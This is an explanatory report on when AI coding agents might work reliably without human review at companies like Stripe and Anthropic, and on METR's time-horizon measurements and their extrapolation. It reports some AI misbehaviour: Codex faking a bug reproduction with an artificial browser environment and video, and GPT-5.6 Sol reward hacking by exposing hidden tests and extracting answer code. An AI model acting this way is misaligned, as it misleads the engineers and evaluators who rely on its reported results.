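# When AI coding agents will work reliably and unsupervised on large company codebases, and how earlier forecasts fared

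## What coding agents do on company software, and what reliable unsupervised work would mean

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. Software companies began using these agents for production work in 2025, and on some teams the agents now write most of the code. People still check most of what the agents write. When that checking could stop depends on the agents' skill, the kind of checking, and the company's software, which differs a good deal from the tasks researchers usually use to measure agents.

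### One change, from ticket to production

*Minions*, a two-part engineering post from the payments company Stripe, describes how the company's in-house coding agents work. For example, when Stripe's test system detects a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, it opens a ticket with a button on it. An engineer presses the button, and an agent starts work on its own machine, which is ready within ten seconds and loaded with a recent copy of the code. The machine has no access to real user data or production services, so Stripe lets the agent run commands without asking permission.

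Stripe then uses the model for open-ended steps, such as writing the change or repairing failed tests, and ordinary code for steps that must always happen, such as running linters (programs that flag style errors and common mistakes) and pushing the change to the shared repository. The push triggers a selection from more than three million automated tests. The system applies ready-made fixes where it has them and sends the other failures back to the agent, which gets one more try. After the second test run, the work returns to the engineer whether or not the tests pass.

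The engineer can send the agent back with new instructions, finish the job by hand, or open a pull request (a proposed change to the codebase) for a colleague to review. So the engineer decides that the work is worth starting and judges the result, and a colleague must approve it before it merges. By March 2026 Stripe was merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that contained no human-written code, and InfoQ (2026) reported that people reviewed all of them.

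At the AI developer Anthropic, agents have taken over some of the steps Stripe leaves to people. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two of the people who build the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Their colleagues can tell a related agent, Claude Tag, to watch a chat channel for bug reports. It then opens a pull request for each one and alerts the engineer who last touched that code, without anyone having to start the individual tasks. In July 2026 Claude Tag accounted for 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. A named code owner still reads every change to the core of the product, but an automated reviewer does the whole review for a growing share of changes to its "outer layers". This change took the team more than six months. It stopped requiring human review of particular files once the automated reviewer seemed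 to catch every problem in them. After each later incident, it turned the changes responsible into tests for that reviewer.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (23 November 2026) describes much the same arrangement for customers. One agent reviews pull requests, another repairs failed tests and merge conflicts, and a third approves any changes that a team-written policy file allows. But according to the announcement, most teams want a person to approve every change.

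After the merge, the company deploys the new version to users and monitors logs, outages and complaints for signs of trouble. At this stage, agents mostly help start the next round of changes. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests. When Luu wrote, the pipeline had produced no known false positives, and a person reviewed each fix.

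Human review is therefore the bottleneck. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents write code faster than anyone can read it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a November survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But these reviews can be superficial. While 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what else a change might affect. Letting agents work without review would remove a check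 that is already partial in many companies.

### How a company's codebase differs from a benchmark task

A typical benchmark task gives the agent more help than work on company software does. It provides a frozen copy of a repository, a written description of the problem, and tests that determine whether the agent's solution is accepted.

Company codebases are also very large. Stripe's has hundreds of millions of lines, and the history of Anthropic's main branch takes up almost 100 gigabytes, according to figures for Anthropic quoted by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. Stripe attaches most of its rules for agents to particular directories, because the full set would fill the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, before the agent started work. Code also tends to grow faster than the staff who maintain it. In Anthropic's *Q&A* with Spotify,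 a Spotify engineer recalled finding that the company's codebase was growing about seven times as fast as its engineering staff.

Codebase size alone may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* describes a test by the technology company Rakuten in which Claude Code spent seven hours adding a method to vLLM, an open-source library of 12.5 million lines. The result matched a reference version with 99.9% numerical accuracy. This is one run, reported by the company that sells Claude Code. An exact specification and a reference version to compare against made the task possible, and ordinary company work often has neither.

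Much of what an agent would need to know is private to the company. Stripe writes most of its back end in an uncommon combination of programming tools and relies on a vast number of in-house libraries that models do not know from training. Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. One engineer interviewed for Anthropic (2025), *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, described a "cold start problem" in which the engineer knew things about the team's code that Claude did not, and doing the job by hand was quicker than explaining them. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that a codebase may be the only copy of its own specification, since nobody knows every branch of it.

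Old dependencies are another source of errors. A change to a shared library can break a service that another department keeps in a different repository, and the agent can't see this from the files it has open. LeadDev's *The autonomous codebase* (2026) gives this as the main reason why producing a pull request is a solved problem but maintaining an old codebase is not. The article is promoted content from Sourcegraph, which sells tools for searching large codebases and so has a commercial interest in this explanation. Such breakages do happen, though, and the 18% figure in Kerner's survey suggests that human reviewers struggle with them too.

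Tests ought to catch such breakage, but they are often missing where an agent needs them. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in interface code that had no tests. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Agents can write the missing tests themselves, but a compiler engineer quoted by Luu described such tests as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review."

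Failures in company software also have more serious consequences than failures on a benchmark. Stripe's code, for example, processes more than $1 trillion in payments a year and has to meet obligations to banks and regulators.

### Success, consistency and severity

"Reliable" covers three quantities that can change independently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which draws on practice in safety-critical engineering, warns that a more capable agent is not necessarily more reliable.

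An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it gets right. Most published measurements report it in some form. A time horizon, for example, is the length of task that agents can finish at a given success rate.

Consistency is whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts the same task. Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. For example, one might always solve the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other ten, while the other has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each attempts every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on 90% of the tasks, and the second does so on only 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A company can learn what kinds of work the first agent is bad at and give that work to people, which is roughly how the Claude Code team decided which files no longer needed a human reader. The second agent's past success on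 a kind of task doesn't show which change will be wrong, so someone or something has to check every change.

Severity is how much harm the failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as heavy-tailed for agents, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the average harm is a poor guide to the worst. Volume also matters, because a company that merges ten times as many changes must cut its rate of serious faults to a tenth to keep their number from rising. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of merged changes are faulty and that one fault in a thousand is serious. At Stripe's 1,300 agent-written changes a week, that would mean about 680 faulty changes a year and a serious one every eighteen months. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the company's own account, reports that its merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to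 over 30,000 in September, with a peak of 30,401. At 30,000 merges a day, the same two rates would produce 300 faulty changes a day and a serious one every three or four days.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds two dimensions, robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, and it can be read as the success rate on less familiar work. Predictability is whether the agent can identify when it is likely to fail, which matters mainly for deciding which changes to send to a person.

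### Three events that a forecast might mean

"Agents will work unsupervised" can refer to any of three events.

*Unassisted completion* means an agent finishes an assigned task without help, but a person still checks the result. An *unreviewed change* reaches production without a person reading it. *Unattended upkeep* means agents maintain a whole commercial system for months, choosing tasks and handling failures themselves, while people set the goals and the budget.

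Each needs a threshold for judging whether it has happened. The thresholds below are conventions, and a bank might want stricter ones than a games studio.

| | Unassisted completion | Unreviewed change | Unattended upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task class | Tickets drawn at random from a company's ordinary queue, each up to a day's work for an engineer who knows the code | Routine changes of that size to a live commercial system, including its payment, permission and data code | All maintenance of one commercial system for at least six months, including upgrades, alerts and bad releases |
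| Error rate | At most 1 ticket in 10 needs help or a substantial rewrite | At most 1 change in 100 is faulty, or 1 in 1,000 where a fault could lose money or expose data | No more serious incidents per month than under the human team |
| Comparison with engineers | First attempts by the team's own engineers at similar tickets | Human-written changes to the same codebase that a colleague has reviewed | The human team's earlier record on that system: incidents, recovery time and cost |
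| Evidence | A log of every ticket assigned, abandoned runs included | Production records for several thousand unread changes, with the severity of each fault | A public record of the whole period that lists every human intervention |

Published figures rarely fit these categories. Stripe reports 1,300 merged pull requests but not the number of runs that engineers started and then abandoned or repaired by hand, so the success rate is unknown. Its engineers also choose which tasks to give the agents. The figure shows that agents commonly complete tasks unassisted at Stripe, but not how often they would succeed on a randomly chosen ticket.

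The error rate for unreviewed changes depends on both the agent and its automatic checks. If an agent gets one change in ten wrong and the checks stop 99% of the wrong ones, one change in a thousand is an escaped fault, a faulty change that passes every check and reaches production. Showing that the true rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 unreviewed changes with no escaped faults, because a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still give about a 5% chance of such a run (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Stripe's agents produce that many changes in less than three weeks, but faults can take much longer to surface, and someone has to count them. In Kerner's survey, only 22% said that their organisations track defects that reach production. Most companies therefore could not compare their agents with their engineers, because they do not know how often their engineers' mistakes reach production.

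The human baseline also varies more than people tend to assume. Luu spent a decade at the chip designer Centaur, where about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers worked without routine code review and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Around 1,000 machines generated and ran tests at all times. Chips differ from payment software, but Luu reports that the same methods have worked on every kind of software he has since tried them on. Centaur used testing to catch the bugs that most software companies expect code review to catch, so a change that nobody has read is not necessarily riskier.

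Unattended maintenance is further off than the number of pull requests would suggest. According to LeadDev's article, it would need triggers, such as a newly published security flaw or a rise in error reports, that start narrowly authorised agents without anyone writing a prompt. The article lists identity, authorisation and budget controls as unsolved problems. Kerner's respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for the result when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of them, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

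Suppose someone had predicted in early 2025 that within eighteen months unsupervised agents would be writing production code for a company that moves a trillion dollars a year. Stripe's agents account for 1,300 pull requests a week and work from request to finished branch with nobody watching, so the forecast was correct if "unsupervised" meant unassisted completion. If it meant that nobody would review the changes, the forecast was wrong about Stripe, where people read all of them. Stripe's experience provides no evidence about unattended upkeep, because its agents cannot touch production at all.

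### Where practice stands in late 2026

Agents now complete many company tasks without help, and a few firms release agents' lower-risk changes without human review, but most companies still have people read most agent-written code before it merges. Agents do not yet maintain large commercial systems unattended, though this is planned. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude.

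That last figure comes from the staff of one AI company, whose best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, now several generations old. Anthropic also noted that respondents may have read "fully delegate" differently, some as needing no checking and others as needing only a light look. The 0–20% range was the lowest of five brackets in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, in which people estimated how much they would be able to delegate a year later. An answer in that bracket could mean nothing at all or nearly a fifth. The company's trends report later attributed the finding to "developers" in general, which the sample does not support.

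Interviews conducted alongside the survey help explain why the share was low. Engineers handed over work that was easy to verify, self-contained, dull or unimportant, and kept design decisions and anything that depended on knowing the organisation. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior would suggest, with a problem that only someone experienced would have seen. Many said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept moved with each new model.

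A later Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, not all of them developers, looks far more optimistic. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of respondents said AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said it could do their whole job. These figures are weaker than the headline, because 51% chose 30% or more but only 18% were clearly above half. Respondents were also estimating what AI could handle, which is a looser standard than what they would hand over without checking.

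## How long a task agents can finish: the measured trend

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures what agents finish on a fixed set of tasks, whereas surveys record what people believe agents can handle. METR reports a time horizon, which is how long a task, in skilled-human time, an agent can finish at a given success rate, usually 50%. The horizon of the best public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. The rate of growth has held up fairly well under reanalysis. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, and the test tasks are tidier than most company tickets.

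### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the measure because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score what a model can do in practice. METR starts with tasks that a program can grade. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one that takes about eight hours, in which the agent has to speed up a trading tool by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

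METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For the 29% of tasks without a usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

Each agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. A March research note by METR (2026) sets out the formula, which is equivalent to

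p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR chooses h and β so that the curve fits the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

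For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of roughly 0.6. The curve then predicts 56% success on eight-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small error in the success rates can move the horizon by hours.

METR calculates the interval by refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The interval therefore mostly reflects chance in which tasks METR included.

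A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they finish. An agent with this horizon has even odds of success across such tasks overall, but its odds on individual tasks vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

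Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases across 26 models, a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed all of them. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve, the figure would be about 60%. So these agents are more consistent on a given task than a 50% success rate suggests.

### Why METR's hours are a new hire's hours

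METR's human testers have never seen the project they work on. To keep the comparison fair, METR writes tasks that require no background knowledge from either the person or the agent. Engineers in an ordinary job would finish equivalent work sooner because they can draw on earlier conversations, unwritten conventions and familiarity with the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

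This matters when using a horizon to estimate which of a company's own tickets an agent can finish. If an engineer who knows the code took a third as long as a newcomer, for example, a 27-hour horizon would cover nine hours of that engineer's work. The agent is a newcomer too, but that doesn't hurt it on METR's tasks, because the instructions contain what it needs. In a company's own codebase, missing context could also lower the agent's success rate, which would shorten the horizon further.

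### From one hour to 27

The table shows METR's 50% horizons for some of the leading models, with 95% intervals in brackets. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of several older models, so some models have two estimates.

| First published | Model | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
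| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | about 12 h (5.3 h to 66 h) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 11.3 h (5 h to 40 h), counting cheating as failure |

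The January re-estimates are slightly too high for the newest models. In March 2026 METR found that a leftover term in its fitting procedure had made every curve too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with new tasks, many of them far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models can finish tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported this as a full working week, citing another outlet. METR counts 167 working hours to a month, or about 39 to a week, so 27 hours is about three and a half working days.

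### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR estimated that the best agents' task horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The November 2026 update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of period. On the original tasks, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days for all models since 2019, 165 days for models since 2023, and 109 days for models since 2024. Later models improved faster, so estimates that exclude the early years are shorter.

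The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On the enlarged set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89, with mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

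The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost exactly what the original tasks had shown for models since 2024. So the horizon's growth sped up earlier, rather than doubling in pace during 2026, and observers at the time saw only part of the change. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

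Comparing two models gives a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out about a year apart, and their horizons on the enlarged task set were 1 hour and 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every three months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that uncertainty alone allows a doubling time of anywhere from two to five months.

The data also aren't enough to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fitted four growth curves and found that all four matched the past equally well but gave different forecasts. Under steady exponential growth, the horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, compared with between mid-2028 and early 2032 under an accelerating curve.

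The doubling time also affects much nearer dates. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the 50% horizon would reach one working month around September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or around June 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

### The old task set ran out of hard tasks

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the enlarged set of 228 tasks. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models had passed too many of its tasks to be told apart. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or longer, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

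Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon is near this limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take that figure literally because there are so few long tasks and the human times for them are so often guesses. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. These results show that the model can do a good deal of day-long work, but they don't establish the task length at which it would start failing half the time.

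Near the top of the range, the shape of the curve also strongly affects the estimate. METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, yet real agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

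A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon just as much. METR had published about 15% of the tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, so a model could in principle have seen them in training. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, where the model had improved sharply on its predecessor, going from 0% to 100% success on one problem. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. For other models, leaving out the public tasks usually changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%.

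The November update included longer tasks, which were meant to fix the shortage of tasks at the top of the length range. The 27-hour figure therefore comes from a different mix of tasks than the 12-hour figure, which may explain part of the gap between them. METR's January revision changed the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, even though the model was the same.

### Errors in the human times

A horizon can be no more accurate than the human task times used to calculate it. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and that 80% of its expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Some of the tasks that seem longest will seem so only because METR overestimated their length. By one rough method, correcting for this would cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a cut of 60% or no cut at all.

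*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Including them raised horizons by 28 to 47%, because giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

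The doubling time is more stable because most errors affect early and late models alike. If every task took twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon would double and the trend line would move up without getting steeper.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope, though. METR might, for instance, have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, raised a similar concern in a January 2026 post for METR. He wrote that most of the longer tasks have no measured human time, so a consistent error in estimating them could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. Suppose METR had overestimated the human time for its longest tasks by a factor of two but had made no error on its one-hour tasks. The rise from one hour to 27 would then be a rise to 13.5, and the average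 doubling time over those 20 months would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2, still shorter than the original seven.

### A stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from which models solved it. They then compared these difficulties with the human times.

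Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes people over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do three-minute tasks could almost do 30-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. The revised curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method on all 12 scores used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

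This casts some doubt on the fast growth of 2024, but it does not explain the shorter doubling time. GPT-4o, a leading model that year, had a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes depending on the setup, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025. Much of that rise was within the flat stretch, where horizons grow with little improvement in skill. But the growth from 1 hour to 12 over the next year was about as fast, and all of it was above the flat stretch.

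Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' underlying ability instead of the time horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They are concerned about tasks longer than those in the old set. Multi-day tasks may include another flat stretch or a steep one, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not show either.

### When the agent cheats

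METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, gives three horizons from the same set of runs. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on its standard setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both are reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended.

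The horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. Counting cheating as success raised it above 270 hours, about nine times the length of the longest task in the set. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR (2026) considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

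For a company deciding what to delegate, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of these figures, because an agent that games the tests on a ticket has not finished the ticket. The figure is a weaker guide to the model's skill, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. It also depends on METR catching the cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs and has several people check them, but any cheat they miss counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

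### Tasks that call for judgment

The November update also included tasks that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on these tasks. In one task, the models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score work. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

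One likely reason for the gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to show. METR designed its timed tasks to be gradable, so they resemble the training more closely than ordinary work does. Kwa thinks it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at least slightly.

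Neither judgment task involved a company's codebase, and designing an evaluation is quite different from fixing a payment service. But company work also includes decisions that can't be checked automatically, such as whether a design will still make sense in a year, and the engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 mostly kept those decisions for themselves. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

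Human time may also predict difficulty less well outside METR's tasks. Kwa points to SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and the model's success rate. Kwa did not know why. If the same were true of a company's tickets, a horizon in hours would not help much in choosing which ones to delegate.

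### What happens at 80%

Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report posted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Opus 4.6's was 12 hours at 50% but about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a tenfold drop.

Part of that factor comes from METR's fitting method. In the test that counted every failure on short tasks as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, making the 50% horizon about four times as long as the 80% horizon. The same two numbers, h and β, determine both horizons, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR has found similar growth trends at 50% and 80%, but the two trends are not independent evidence.

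Critics disagree about which way the 80% figures err. METR's research note found that reasonable changes to the method mostly raise them, in some cases doubling them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results for Opus 4.6. METR also estimated the model's 80% horizon from its success rates at each task length, without assuming a particular curve, and got about 1 hour 7 minutes. So the model seems to succeed about 80% of the time on METR's own tasks of around an hour.

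The figures could still be far too long for other kinds of work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks.

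## Turning a 50% success rate into 99% or 99.9%

A company that releases code changes without anyone reading them needs a success rate far above the 50% used to define the 27-hour horizon, even if automatic checks catch some failures. Thomas Kwa of METR puts the required rate at 98% or more for some work that is critical and hard to verify. Forecasters calculate the horizon at such rates from the 50% horizon by assuming a shape for the curve that relates success rate to task length. For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, plausible curves give a 99% horizon of anywhere from under a minute to 23 minutes.

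### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest curve. It assumes an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. That would happen if the agent had to get every step in a chain right and could not recover from a mistake.

Suppose the agent has a chance q of getting through any one minute. Its chance of getting through t minutes is q multiplied by itself t times, or qᵗ. At the 50% horizon, T50, that chance is one half, which fixes q and gives

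S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Running an agent with a one-day horizon twice therefore does not give it a two-day horizon.

Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives T50 × log₂(1/p). A model with a 27-hour horizon would then manage:

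- 8.7 hours at 80%
- 4.1 hours at 90%
- 23 minutes at 99%
- 2.3 minutes at 99.9%

When the success rate is above 90%, the failure rate is almost proportional to the length of the task, so tasks about a tenth as long fail a tenth as often.

### The logistic curve

METR's own curve, with its slope β, can be written in terms of odds as

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon at success rate p is therefore h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so anyone who knows the 50% and 80% horizons can work out β and extend the curve to 99%.

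If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, h, then 4^(1/β) = 5 and β is about 0.86. The 99% horizon is then h/207. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon is about 8 minutes and the 99.9% horizon is 32 seconds.

### What the measured ratios favour

The constant-hazard model has no β to adjust, so its 80% horizon must be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. The measured ratios are all lower than 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. A later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's was 5.5 times shorter, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about ten times shorter.

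The tenfold gap for Opus 4.6 is probably too large, because a few stray failures on very short tasks flatten its fitted curve. In its March 2026 research note, METR also fitted a single slope to all models, which predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 scores. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. After correcting for noise in the human times, the ratio is between a fifth and a sixth under each of the four curves for which the note gives both figures. A fifth therefore seems the best single guess, though the ratio could be different for a model with a longer horizon.

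Ord has since dropped the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was persuaded by a reanalysis of METR's data that used Weibull curves. These have an extra number, k, that lets the risk change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The risk of failure is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, and most were around 0.6. For a given 50% horizon, a model with a lower k succeeds more often on very long tasks but fails more often on short ones, so its 99% horizon is shorter.

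The table applies these curves to a 27-hour model.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% one | Logistic, 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% one | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 h | 5.4 h | 2.7 h | 4.1 h |
| 90% | 4.1 h | 2.1 h | 42 min | 1.2 h |
| 99% | 23 min | 8 min | 47 s | 1.4 min |
| 99.9% | 2.3 min | 32 s | 1 s | 2 s |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports a twentyfold difference between their 99% horizons. If the two curves pass through the same 50% and 80% points, their 99% horizons differ only about twofold for k = 0.6, so most of the twentyfold difference must come from how each curve fits the rest of the data. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data.

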